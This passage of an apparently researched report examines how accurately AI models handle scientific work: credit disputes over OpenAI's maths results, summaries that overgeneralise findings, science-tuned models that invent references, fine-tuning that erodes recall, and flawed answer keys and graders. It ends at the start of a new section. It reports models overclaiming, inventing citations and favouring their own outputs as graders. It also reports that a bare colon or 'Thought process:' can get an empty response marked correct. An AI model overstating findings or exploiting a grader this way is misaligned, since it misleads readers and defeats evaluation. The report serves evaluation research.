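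The other complaint concerned groups, algebraic structures used to describe symmetry. OpenAI's model found a group that simpler groups cannot approximate in a certain way, settling an old question. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge and colleagues found that the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. He said OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to credit these ideas properly in the paper, and blamed the company's publicity. Its announcement had claimed the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade".

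OpenAI changed that wording. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results, was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians, and would make small updates to the paper. This doesn't directly answer Miller's complaint, which was about credit rather than correctness.

An earlier OpenAI proof had drawn a similar complaint. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes a mathematician who had recognised "very similar ideas in the literature that weren't credited" in that proof.

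To check for missing credit, a specialist identifies the steps the proof depends on and looks for earlier versions of each. This is difficult because an older paper may express the same idea in different notation. Mossel points out that outsiders cannot search the training data of most leading models, so they can't tell whether a model came up with an argument or reproduced it from that data. An author who learns of an earlier publication should cite it in either case, but a charge of copying needs evidence about where the idea came from.

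That evidence is central to the September dispute over OpenAI's solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. Alpöge works for its competitor Anthropic. TNW, a technology news site, had not verified Buckmaster's account of his private conversations with OpenAI and said no independent account had emerged.

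A literature search cannot settle a claim about unpublished work. An independent reviewer would have to examine what data OpenAI's model had received and when. Mossel had already proposed that companies publish the full record of prompts and responses behind such results.

Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, used an open letter to criticise the AI industry's rush to solve problems. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that OpenAI included procedures for revising papers and handling citations when it released its 722 manuscripts in October. Those procedures allow OpenAI to add missing credit after publication, but specialists still have to notice the omission.

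### How summaries overstate findings

A summary can cite the right paper and still claim more than the paper found. For example, a study might report that a treatment "reduced symptoms in 40 adults over six weeks", and a model might summarise this as "The treatment reduces symptoms."

The summary omits that the participants were adults, so a reader may assume that the treatment works for children. It omits the six weeks, so the benefit may seem permanent. It also omits the number of participants, so the reader may not realize that the evidence was limited. Changing "reduced" to "reduces" turns a result from one study into a general rule about the treatment.

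A checker that looks for matching text may accept the summary because the paper includes the claim that the treatment reduced symptoms. To detect the overstatement, the checker should list the limits in the original (who took part, how many, for how long and compared with what) and check which ones the summary keeps. "Symptoms fell in 40 adults during a six-week study" is short but still includes who took part, how many and for how long. It also avoids claiming that the treatment caused the improvement, which the study could show only with a suitable comparison group.

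This check can also raise false alarms. "The treatment reduces symptoms" might be true if many large trials had found the same benefit in children and adults, although it would still be an unfaithful summary of this study. The word "reduces" may also appear in the paper's conclusion, in which case the model has only repeated the paper's overstatement.

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured how often models' summaries make broader claims than the original texts support. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, looking for unqualified general statements, shifts from the past tense to the present, and recommendations that the original had not made. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Newer models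 tended to do worse than older ones.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with summaries written by people. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The ratio of frequencies is smaller than this odds ratio. For example, if 20% of the human summaries had contained a broad generalisation, about 55% of the models' summaries would have, which is less than three times the human share.

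The study is good evidence that these models often left out the limits of a finding, but weaker evidence of how often they misled readers, because a sentence in the present tense is not always an overstatement. Developers have since replaced the models, so only a repeat of the test on current ones would show whether they do the same.

Checking a summary for overclaiming requires comparing it with its source, not just measuring how confident it sounds. Abu Ahmad and colleagues knew of no measure designed for overclaiming, so one of their stand-ins was a program that rates how certain each sentence sounds on a scale from 1 to 6. Its ratings were unrelated to their measures of factual accuracy. "The treatment reduces symptoms" may sound no more certain than "Water boils at 100°C at sea level", so a reader needs the evidence to tell which one overclaims.

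## Does training on scientific papers make a model more accurate?

Further training on scientific text has generally not made general-purpose models more accurate, and it has made their references worse. The evidence that it also makes their factual claims worse is weaker, because it comes mostly from an automatic checker whose results barely match human judgments. One 2026 study found gains from scientific text, but only after language models had cleaned up and partly rewritten the text.

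### Why better text might not help

A model imitates its training text, so training it on text with fewer errors should reduce the errors in its output. Galactica's team chose its corpus partly hoping for this effect. Developers now more often fine-tune a finished general model, which means training it further on scientific material.

Training a general model further on scientific papers may not make it more accurate, for several reasons. The model has probably already seen much of the freely available literature, so the extra training may add little. The training also changes the parameters that store the model's existing knowledge. Papers contain mistakes and outdated findings, and a model may learn a paper's assertive style more easily than its facts.

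### How SciFactCheck compares models

Abu Ahmad and colleagues built the benchmark SciFactCheck to test whether fine-tuning improves accuracy. It has 2,500 prompts, 500 in each of five domains: engineering, life sciences, physical sciences and mathematics, social and behavioural sciences, and arts and humanities. For each prompt, the model must write a 200-word paragraph from memory about a given concept, such as flexible electronics or hate speech. In response to a second prompt, it must provide references to support the paragraph.

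The researchers tested eighteen models. They compared each of the seven science-tuned models with the general model it was built on, so that differences in size or original training would not distort the result. The remaining four were two other open models and two commercial ones, GPT-4o-mini and Perplexity's Sonar.

The researchers scored each paragraph's claims with OpenFActScore, using an encyclopedia article in place of a survey paper for the arts and humanities. They also ran VeriScore, which searches the web, but only for eight models because of the cost. They used two proxies for overclaiming. One was the program's rating of how certain a text sounds, on a scale from 1 to 6. The other was the model's internal confidence, the average logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens it wrote. An average of −0.125 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 88%.

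For references, they devised a score called CiteVal. If a model gives n references and v of them exist, then

$$P = \frac{v}{n}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{v}{M},\, 1\right), \qquad \text{CiteVal} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

M is 5, the median number of references across all models and prompts. A model that gives eight references, four of them real, has P = 0.5 and R = 0.8, so it scores 0.8/1.3, or 0.62. A model that gives two references, both real, scores 0.57. CiteVal can therefore rank a list with four invented references above a list with none. It also doesn't check whether a real reference supports the paragraph.

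### What the comparison found

As a group, the science-tuned models did worse than the general models on support and references. Their wording was slightly more assertive, and their internal confidence was lower. The table gives median scores. Cohen's d is the difference between the group averages, measured in standard deviations, and is positive where the general models scored higher.

| Measure | General | Science-tuned | Cohen's d |
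|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFActScore | 0.667 | 0.632 | 0.15 |
| VeriScore | 0.647 | 0.600 | 0.13 |
| CiteVal | 0.182 | 0.000 | 0.22 |
| Certainty of wording (1–6) | 4.837 | 4.869 | −0.15 |
| Internal confidence | −0.125 | −0.154 | 0.36 |

All five differences are statistically significant, but with 2,500 prompts per model even tiny differences would be. If scores followed a normal distribution, a d of 0.15 would mean that a random paragraph from a general model scores higher than a random one from a science-tuned model about 54% of the time. The difference in wording is 0.03 points on a scale from 1 to 6, too small for a reader to notice.

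The individual pairs are more informative. Each score below is an average, with the general model first, and sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Science-tuned model | OpenFActScore | CiteVal | Certainty of wording | Internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciTulu 7 | 0.627 → 0.632 | 0.059 → 0.013 | Higher | Lower |
| SciTulu 70 | 0.656 → 0.655 | 0.300 → 0.177 | Higher | Higher |
| SciLitLLM 7 | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.250 → 0.212 | Lower | Lower |
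| SciLitLLM 14 | 0.667 → 0.604 | 0.323 → 0.278 | Lower | Higher |
| S1-Base 8 | 0.671 → 0.605 | 0.274 → 0.164 | Higher | Lower |
| S1-Base 32 | 0.660 → 0.608 | 0.373 → 0.231 | Higher | Higher |
| OpenScholar 8 | 0.650 → 0.628 | 0.400 → 0.327 | No clear change | Lower |

Only CiteVal fell in all seven pairs. Abu Ahmad and colleagues emphasise that science-tuned models are "internally less confident yet linguistically more assertive", but only two pairs, SciTulu 7 and S1-Base 8, clearly show both changes. Internal confidence fell in the four smallest pairs and rose in the three largest. The group comparison also includes two Llama 2 models that are not in any pair and had unusually high internal confidence. Leaving them out shrinks the gap between the group averages by more than half.

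A model's low internal confidence can also reflect a choice between wordings rather than doubt about a fact. If "large" and "big" fit equally well, the model gives each a lower probability, even when the fact is certain.

Only one of the three science-trained models compared on VeriScore beat its general counterpart. OpenScholar scored 0.629 against 0.604, while SciLitLLM 7 scored 0.549 against 0.594 and SciTulu 70 scored 0.653 against 0.662. Abu Ahmad and colleagues think OpenScholar did better because it can retrieve papers, but they also say they gave the models no external context.

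Paragraph length is a likelier explanation, because VeriScore's formula rewards extra claims. OpenScholar made 19.2 claims per paragraph and its general model made 17.8. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that the web results supported about 63% of OpenScholar's claims and 62% of its general model's. SciLitLLM 7 wrote shorter paragraphs than its general model, with 14.4 claims against 17.1, and the same calculation gives about 64% for SciLitLLM 7 and 63% for its general model. The VeriScore results therefore don't clearly show that fine-tuning changed the share of supported claims.

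A model's CiteVal score also depends on how many references it gives. SciTulu 70 gave 2.1 references per prompt and its general model gave 5.1, so SciTulu 70's lower score does not prove that it invented a larger share. S1-Base 32 gave no references for 304 of the 2,500 prompts, while its general model gave none for three. If those prompts scored zero, leaving them out would raise S1-Base 32's average only to about 0.26, still well below the general model's 0.37, so declining to answer does not explain its lower score.

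### What the human pilot adds

The human pilot gives little support to the OpenFActScore results, because the tool's verdicts showed almost no agreement with the annotators' beyond chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.05). VeriScore's kappa was 0.27.

A noisy checker would normally shrink a difference between two models rather than create one, so the drops of five to seven points in four pairs need another explanation. They may be real, but the scoring method could also have contributed. S1-Base made more claims than the general models it was compared with, and a correct claim counts as unsupported if the survey paper omits it. SciLitLLM made fewer claims, and this version of OpenFActScore penalises very short answers.

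The pilot could not answer this question, because its 958 claims came from GPT-4o-mini and Sonar, and neither model is science-tuned. The researchers chose 50 concepts, the five highest-scoring and five lowest-scoring in each domain. The two annotators in each domain agreed 77% of the time on whether a claim was worth checking scientifically (kappa 0.29). Both accepted "Micropores are less than 2 nanometers in size". They disagreed about "Silver nanoparticles provide superior antibacterial coatings for medical implants", which doesn't say what the coatings are superior to.

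VeriScore's results matched human judgments on 79% of claims in the life sciences but only 58% in the arts and humanities. This may be partly because its searches for arts and humanities claims drew on Facebook more often than any other website.

CiteVal was more accurate. One annotator checked each of 115 references from SciTulu 7 and Llama 3.1, and the program was right about 104 of them. It accepted eight invented references and rejected three real ones. The sample is small, but it includes references from a science-tuned model, and this check makes the drop in CiteVal scores the study's most reliable finding.

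### What the models were tuned to do

Developers had tuned these models in different ways for different tasks. SciLitLLM's training included about 73,000 textbooks and 625,000 journal articles, and S1-Base's included 170 million papers. SciTulu learned from example instructions, many about reading scientific literature, and had no extra stage of training on whole papers. The study therefore shows how several existing models perform, but it can't isolate the effect of training on papers.

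Testing models without access to papers puts OpenScholar at a particular disadvantage. *OpenScholar* (2024) describes a system that searches a store of papers and uses feedback from the model to revise its answers. Turner (2026), a data scientist at the University of Virginia, notes that the system outperforms GPT-4o on scientific literature tasks despite being much smaller. Tuning a model to use retrieved papers may not improve what it writes without them.

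The science-tuned models were also small or old by 2026 standards. The largest, SciTulu 70, is based on Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. The results may not apply to a much larger model tuned in the same way.

### What happens when a model learns new facts

Controlled experiments show that fine-tuning can damage a model's existing knowledge. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked Google's PaLM 2-S model simple questions, such as where a town is located. They called a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

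The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly, and its accuracy on the test questions fell as it did so. With k and u for the known and unknown facts learned so far, as shares of the whole training set, the researchers' fitted equation was

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

For a training set split equally between known and unknown facts, the equation predicts 40.6% accuracy once the model has learned only the known half and 36.4% once it has learned everything. The damage was worst when every fact was unknown. After 50 passes through such a set, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the questions it had previously always got right. Stopping after five to ten passes kept that figure at 95.6%, but by then the model had learned few of the new facts.

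Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in newer models and looked for its cause. In one small model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed high.

The names in the new facts mattered more than the number of facts. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When random codes replaced the invented names, a million new facts caused almost no forgetting, which suggests that the model was not running out of capacity. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way. If so, papers about new drugs or genes with familiar-looking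 names could be especially disruptive, though the experiment did not test this.

Kaplan and colleagues avoided most of this damage by adding a penalty for moving too far from the word probabilities of an earlier copy of the model. The penalty cut the loss from about 15 points to two, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. The poor results of science-tuned models may therefore be due as much to the training method as to the training data.

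Learning a fact in one form also doesn't guarantee that a model can use it in another. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), fine-tuned models correctly answered up to 80% of questions that resembled the training data. But they recalled nothing about newly introduced entities with uncommon names, and failed every question in a test of more advanced reasoning.

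### Medical models and their general versions

Medicine has had specialised models for longer, and they show a similar pattern. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, 2024) compared ten medical language models with the general models they were built on. On questions about clinical notes, the medical model did better in 26.7% of comparisons, tied in 16.7% and did worse in 56.7%. A shorter version of the same research, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong and colleagues, 2024), covered seven of these medical models. They did better in 12.1% of comparisons, did worse in 38.2% and tied in the rest.

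*Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models* (2024) suggests that further training on biomedical papers may not help because it repeats text already in the model's training data. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, which probably included nearly all the biomedical text freely available online. Training on unpublished hospital records might still add something.

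The review *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) reports a much larger gap. The median general model gave hallucination-free answers 76.6% of the time and the median medical model 51.3%, although the two groups did not differ significantly in ordinary accuracy. The models' age may explain part of this gap. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) found in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* that recent general models had high starting scores on a medical hallucination test, while the low starting scores came from older models, often including the medical ones.

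### When scientific text did help

Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Darwinism Part I*, found that scientific text can help if a model is trained on enough of it in a suitable form. They trained two small models from scratch on web pages, mathematics and code, without scientific content. They then trained two copies of each model for another 600 billion tokens, one on more of the same text and the other on a mix that was half scientific text.

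Training on books and papers that had only been filtered brought almost no improvement. The researchers therefore had a language model clean up the text by removing reference lists and repairing broken equations. A larger model then rewrote many of the papers, filling in skipped steps, explaining terms and adding analogies. With this material, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 2.12 points higher than its counterpart across more than 20 benchmarks, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.95 points higher. On multiple-choice questions drawn from other scientific books and papers, the gains were 5.60 and 8.40 points.

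This is good evidence that the form of scientific text matters, and it fits the earlier explanation that research papers omit steps a model needs to learn. It doesn't contradict the results for fine-tuned models, because Qin and colleagues started with models that had seen hardly any science. Some of the benefit may have come from the larger model's knowledge, since using a better model for the rewriting raised scores by another half a point. The tests used benchmark questions, so they don't show whether a model trained this way would write paragraphs with fewer false claims or invented references.

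## How far can answer keys and graders be trusted?

Answer keys and automatic graders are usually good enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but often not to tell two strong models apart. Auditors have found errors in about 6% of the questions in one widely used test and 42% of the problems in another. Automatic graders also make mistakes, and experts disagree about a sizeable minority of hard questions. An evaluator can correct a score for a grader's mistakes, but only with a sample of similar answers that experts have marked.

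### What audits of answer keys found

MMLU, the multiple-choice test that includes the high-school mathematics questions used to evaluate Galactica, has a modest error rate overall but a very high one in some subjects. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), researchers reviewed thousands of its questions by hand and checked the original source wherever they could find it. They estimated that about 6.5% of all the questions contain an error, compared with 57% in virology. Their corrected collection, MMLU-Redux, labels each error by type. Even with that information, the questions were difficult to correct automatically.

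In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised examples from fifteen popular tests to remove wrong and ambiguous items. The same group then produced GSM8K-Platinum, a cleaned version of the grade-school problems in GSM8K. They inspected the 219 of 1,319 test problems on which at least one model disagreed with the key, then removed 110 and corrected the answers to ten. This method takes less work than checking every problem, but it can't find an error in the key that every model also makes.

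Epoch AI revised its estimate of FrontierMath's error rate much further. When it released the test, it estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. In October 2025, its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and used 10% as a cautious figure. In a May 2026 update to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it corrected 135 problems in June and removed another 12, for a total of 147 of the original 350, or 42%.

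This casts doubt on the October analysis. Epoch AI had found that models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 (57%) at least once, and guessed that the models of the time would solve no more than 70% even with repeated attempts. In June, it corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers, leaving 172 (also 57%) unchanged. The match is probably partly a coincidence, since a model can solve a problem whose flaw does not affect the answer. Still, errors in the answer key probably explain some of the apparent limit on the models.

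### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and researchers. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using independent specialists and a program that searches the literature. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that published research showed about 29% of the answers to be incorrect or misleading. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, adds that the literature supported about half of the answers and that the verdict on another 20% depended on interpretation.

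In reply to FutureHouse, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that reviewers did not have to verify a solution fully if doing so would take more than five minutes. But its own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health found that experts disputed about 18% of the answers, compared with the 29% FutureHouse reported. Across all subjects, the figure was 15.4%. Several reviewers looked at the questions, and the question writers could answer objections. Counting every question to which at least one expert objected raised the 18% to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result.

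They also argued that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, so a literature search may not confirm them. This is a fair defence of the contributors, but it doesn't make these questions good test items, because nobody outside the laboratory can check the answers.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) later audited the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They combined reviews by outside specialists with repeated attempts by leading models, and their own experts made the final decisions. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Many revisions affected only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which is not scored. The table shows accuracy on the text-only questions before and after the audit, first for the whole exam and then for the questions whose wording or answer changed.

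| Model | Whole exam | Changed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 48.2% | 19.0% → 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% → 46.8% | 20.0% → 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% → 43.3% | 14.4% → 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% → 38.8% | 14.2% → 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% → 38.2% | 14.2% → 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% → 36.4% | 7.9% → 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% → 29.0% | 8.3% → 43.1% |

GPT-5.2 gained about 10 points on the whole exam and 38 on the changed questions. If the changed questions account for the whole gain, they make up about 26% of the exam (9.95/38.04). The same calculation for most of the other models gives nearly the same figure, which is closer to FutureHouse's estimate than to Phan and colleagues' 15.4%.

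Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which makes Qwen, but Qwen gained no more from the corrections than its rivals did. A more serious concern is that language models helped to check the answers, so the corrected key may favour answers that models tend to give. Every model did better on the changed questions than on the whole exam, which fits this suspicion. But the models would also do better if the changed questions were easier, and the way the exam's makers chose their questions gives a reason to expect that they were.

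### Why hard tests attract wrong answers

Phan and colleagues accepted a question only if leading models failed it. A model can fail a question because it is hard or because its answer key is wrong, so an easy question with a wrong key will also pass this filter.

Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to submit questions, and the models failed about 13,000 of them. If 5% of the attempts had a wrong answer key and the models failed all of those, that would be 3,500 questions, or 27% of the 13,000 that went on to human review. A small error rate among contributors becomes a large one in the test unless reviewers catch the errors. The same risk applies to any benchmark whose makers discard questions that models get right.

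Some corrections are open to argument. One question in the exam was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each token. It asked what share of the draft the second model should accept if both are the same model. The original answer was "less than 1", because computer chips round numbers slightly differently during drafting and checking. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory, but the original answer may be correct when the algorithm runs on a real computer.

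### What a 10% error rate does to scores

If 10% of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect model scores 90%. For other models, let *a* be the share of correctly keyed questions that the model gets right, and *m* the share of wrongly keyed ones on which its response happens to match the key. Then

$$\text{score} = 0.9\,a + 0.1\,m$$

With m = 0, a model that is 99% accurate scores 89.1% and one that is 95% accurate scores 85.5%. The weaker model makes five times as many mistakes but loses only about a third more marks.

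Errors in the answer key can also reverse the order of two strong models. If 10% of the key is wrong, models with accuracies of 98% and 97% score 88.2% and 87.3% when neither matches any of the wrong answers. The weaker model moves ahead if it matches more than 9% of the wrong answers and the stronger one matches none. This could happen if the weaker model had seen the test's answers during training or shared a misconception with the people who wrote them. A score clearly above 90% on such a test would be a warning sign that a model is matching the key's errors.

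Faulty problems in GSM8K hid an eightfold difference in errors between two models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using extended reasoning, and the largest Llama 3.1 model each made 45 apparent errors on the original benchmark. On GSM8K-Platinum, the cleaned version, Claude made two errors and Llama made 17.

Errors in the answer key lower a weak model's score much less than a strong model's. If 10% of Galactica's high-school mathematics questions had a wrong key, and it matched a quarter of those wrong keys by guessing, its 32.6% would correspond to an accuracy of about 33.4% on the sound questions. Errors in the key therefore can't explain its poor result. They matter far more for today's models, which score over 90% on MMLU, because a 6.5% error rate implies a ceiling of about 93.5%.

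Larger differences between models usually remain after errors in a benchmark are corrected. The order of the seven models on Humanity's Last Exam did not change, although Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's posts, reports that the FrontierMath correction also raised scores and left rankings broadly similar.

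Wrong keys can also make models look overconfident, because confident, correct answers are marked wrong. GPT-5.2's calibration error on the changed questions fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections.

### How well do automatic graders agree with experts?

Phan and colleagues graded responses to Humanity's Last Exam with OpenAI's o3-mini. They told it to decide only whether a response matched the key, without solving the problem or arguing for a different answer. This makes the marking more consistent, but even a grader that follows these instructions perfectly will repeat every error in the key.

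The choice of grader can change results even when the task is matching short answers, the easiest kind of grading. In a comparison on olympiad-level problems, replacing a specialised grader with GPT-5 mini changed both the scores and the ranking of five leading models. Human checkers examined a sample of sound questions on which the two graders disagreed and found that the specialised grader was wrong in 96.4% of cases. The graders disagreed more often on harder problems.

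Automatic graders of whole proofs improved quickly during 2025. Early that year, some greatly inflated scores on the USA Mathematical Olympiad. By the summer, the best models matched human verdicts on roughly 85% of proofs in the Open Proof Corpus, while human judges matched each other on about 90%. In November, Google DeepMind reported correlations above 0.9 between an automatic grader's scores for a set of models and experts' scores. Such a correlation shows that the grader can rank models, but its verdict on any particular proof may still be wrong, because mistakes in both directions can cancel out in a model's average.

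OpenAI's HealthBench uses a grader to check whether medical responses meet criteria written by physicians. As the grader, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician did in five of seven areas. This is encouraging, but the physicians often disagreed with one another, which made that standard easier to meet.

Agreement is worse on scientific paragraphs. In SciFactCheck's human pilot, the better of the two tools matched people on 69% of claims. Even a much higher figure can mislead, because if 85% of a text's claims are true, a grader that accepts every claim will agree with a perfect expert 85% of the time and find no errors. An evaluator therefore needs separate figures for how often a grader accepts true claims and how often it accepts false ones.

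A Lean proof needs no such grader, but the formal statement of the problem serves as the answer key. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes 68 problems, 18 of which an AI system translated into Lean. Epoch AI's staff found no faults in an initial review, but warned that they were not Lean experts and that errors might remain.

### What graders reward besides correctness

An answer can score higher with a model grader just because it is longer. In a 2023 experiment, researchers padded lists with reworded copies of existing items. GPT-3.5 rated the padded answer higher 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 9% of the time. Stronger graders evidently resist crude padding, but the experiment doesn't show how they treat long answers that look informative.

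Confident wording can also raise an answer's score. EMBER, a 2025 benchmark, added phrases of certainty or doubt to answers without changing their content, and found that graders, including GPT-4o, marked down the doubtful versions. This is a particular problem for scientific text, where "may reduce symptoms" is often more accurate than "reduces symptoms". Developers who train a model on such a grader's verdicts also teach it to leave out these qualifiers.

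Graders also tend to favour models from their own family. Google found that models rated their own outputs about three percentage points higher than those of other models when checking whether answers stuck to a supplied document. It therefore averaged the ratings of graders from different companies, which reduces this bias but doesn't correct for a preference for confident prose that all the graders share.

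Some graders accept responses with no content. Researchers at Tencent and two universities showed in 2025 that several widely used models could mark a response as correct when it contained only a colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". Adding a few blank or obviously wrong responses to a test would reveal this fault with almost no extra work.

### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

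Suppose a grader accepts 95% of true claims and 40% of false ones. In a text with 100 claims, 80 of them true, it accepts 76 true claims and 8 false ones, so the text scores 84%. An evaluator sees only that score and has to infer the share of true claims from it.

Let *t* be the true share, *s* the grader's acceptance rate for true claims, *f* its acceptance rate for false ones, and *q* the share of all claims that it accepts. Accepted claims are either true or false, so

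$$q = s\,t + f\,(1 - t), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad t = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

With the numbers above,

$$t = \frac{0.84 - 0.40}{0.95 - 0.40} = 0.80$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Without the correction, the grader makes bad texts look much better than they are. A text in which 40% of the claims are true would score 62%.

The two acceptance rates must come from expert-marked claims in text similar to the text being tested. A grader that easily spots a false birthplace may miss an exaggerated trial result, because the drug and disease named are still correct. The table shows how much the estimate depends on *f* when the grader accepts 84% of a text's claims and 95% of true claims.

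| False claims that the grader accepts | Estimated true share |
|---|---|
| 20% | 85% |
| 40% | 80% |
| 60% | 69% |

Suppose an evaluator measures *f* as 20% on biographies and uses that figure for medical summaries, where *f* is actually 60%. The evaluator would overstate the accuracy of the summaries by 16 points.

The correction also makes the result less precise. If the 84% comes from 500 claims, and the acceptance rates come from 200 true claims and 50 false ones marked by experts, the 95% margin of error around the 80% is about nine points either way. Most of the uncertainty comes from dividing by s − f, here 0.55, which nearly doubles any sampling error in the 84%. The margin grows as the two acceptance rates approach each other, and no formula can correct the result if the grader accepts false claims as often as true ones.

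Comparing two models requires expert-marked samples from both, because the grader's error rates may differ between them. Suppose 80% of each model's claims are true, and the grader accepts 95% of the true claims. One model writes more confidently, so the grader accepts 50% of its false claims but only 40% of the other model's. The confident model then scores 86% and the other 84%, even though they are equally accurate.

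The formula estimates an average but cannot identify individual errors. In the text with 100 claims, eight of the 84 accepted claims are false and four of the 16 rejected claims are true. Someone who wants to use the text still has to find those 12 grading errors.

### How often experts disagree

The correction assumes that the experts' marks are right, which they often aren't on hard questions. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, specialists who had or were pursuing doctorates answered only 65% of the questions in their own fields correctly, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in hindsight.

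The measured error rate also depends on how experts' opinions are combined. If three reviewers each wrongly object to 10% of sound questions, independently of one another, at least one of them will object to 27% (1 − 0.9³). Counting every objection therefore exaggerates the number of errors, as Phan and colleagues complained. But a majority vote can overrule the only reviewer who knows the relevant evidence. In several of Phan and colleagues' cases, one expert confirmed the answer with a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed. Reviewers should therefore see each other's evidence before they vote.

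Proofs cause fewer disputes about what is true, but referees can still disagree about how serious a flaw is, as they did over the borderline proofs in First Proof's June round. Howlett notes that those referees spent two days on a review that usually takes about half a year.

### Keys that go out of date

A correct answer key can become outdated within a year. In March 2025, the official count of Saturn's moons rose from 146 to 274, so a model that gives the current number would be marked wrong under a 2024 key that lists 146. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asks for the closed syllables in a verse of a psalm "based on the latest research" into medieval Hebrew pronunciation and names four scholars, so the correct answer could change when they next publish.

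Adding a date solves the problem for counts and records. The answer to "How many known moons did Saturn have at the end of 2024?" will not change. A date helps less when the evidence is disputed, because specialists can disagree about what the research of a given year established. Zhai and colleagues have a category for problems that later theory has invalidated, but it was not the most common defect in any of the five subjects whose revisions they analysed. Most of the wrong answers in that exam had apparently been wrong from the start.

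Once an answer key is corrected, scores on the old and new versions are no longer comparable. Phan and colleagues plan a regularly updated version of their exam, called HLE-Rolling. To show progress on such a test, evaluators must rerun older models on each new version, which is impossible once a company has withdrawn a model. If evaluators published each model's individual answers, others could re-mark them when the key changes but the question doesn't.

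### Who should decide contested items?

The person who wrote a question knows it best but has a reason to defend it. Humanity's Last Exam offered $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship for every accepted question. Question writers should therefore supply evidence but not vote on disputed answers. The same applies to companies whose models are taking the test, including Alibaba, whose own experts made the final decisions in HLE-Verified.

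That leaves specialists with no stake in the result, and they may not agree either. Zhai and colleagues kept their 689 uncertain questions and recorded why each was uncertain and what kind of specialist could settle it. This is more honest than forcing a verdict, but the questions make up 28% of the exam, so a model's score could change by many points depending on how evaluators treat them. Evaluators should leave them out of the main score and report them separately until someone produces decisive evidence. If specialists in the field really do disagree, the key could instead accept "the evidence is divided" as correct.

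## What would a serious factuality evaluation of scientific text need?

A serious evaluation would have experts check a random sample of claims from text that a tool wrote under normal conditions, and would also measure how many errors those experts miss. No published evaluation of scientific writing meets every requirement below. A full evaluation would take roughly 3,000 hours of expert time, but a team with less than a tenth of that could still produce a useful estimate.

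The example here is an invented tool, Tool X, which searches the web and writes encyclopedia articles on scientific topics. One real tool of this kind is Grokipedia, which xAI launched in October 2025. According to *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), xAI's Grok model writes the articles and assembles their citations. Readers can suggest corrections but cannot edit the articles.

### The claim and the topics

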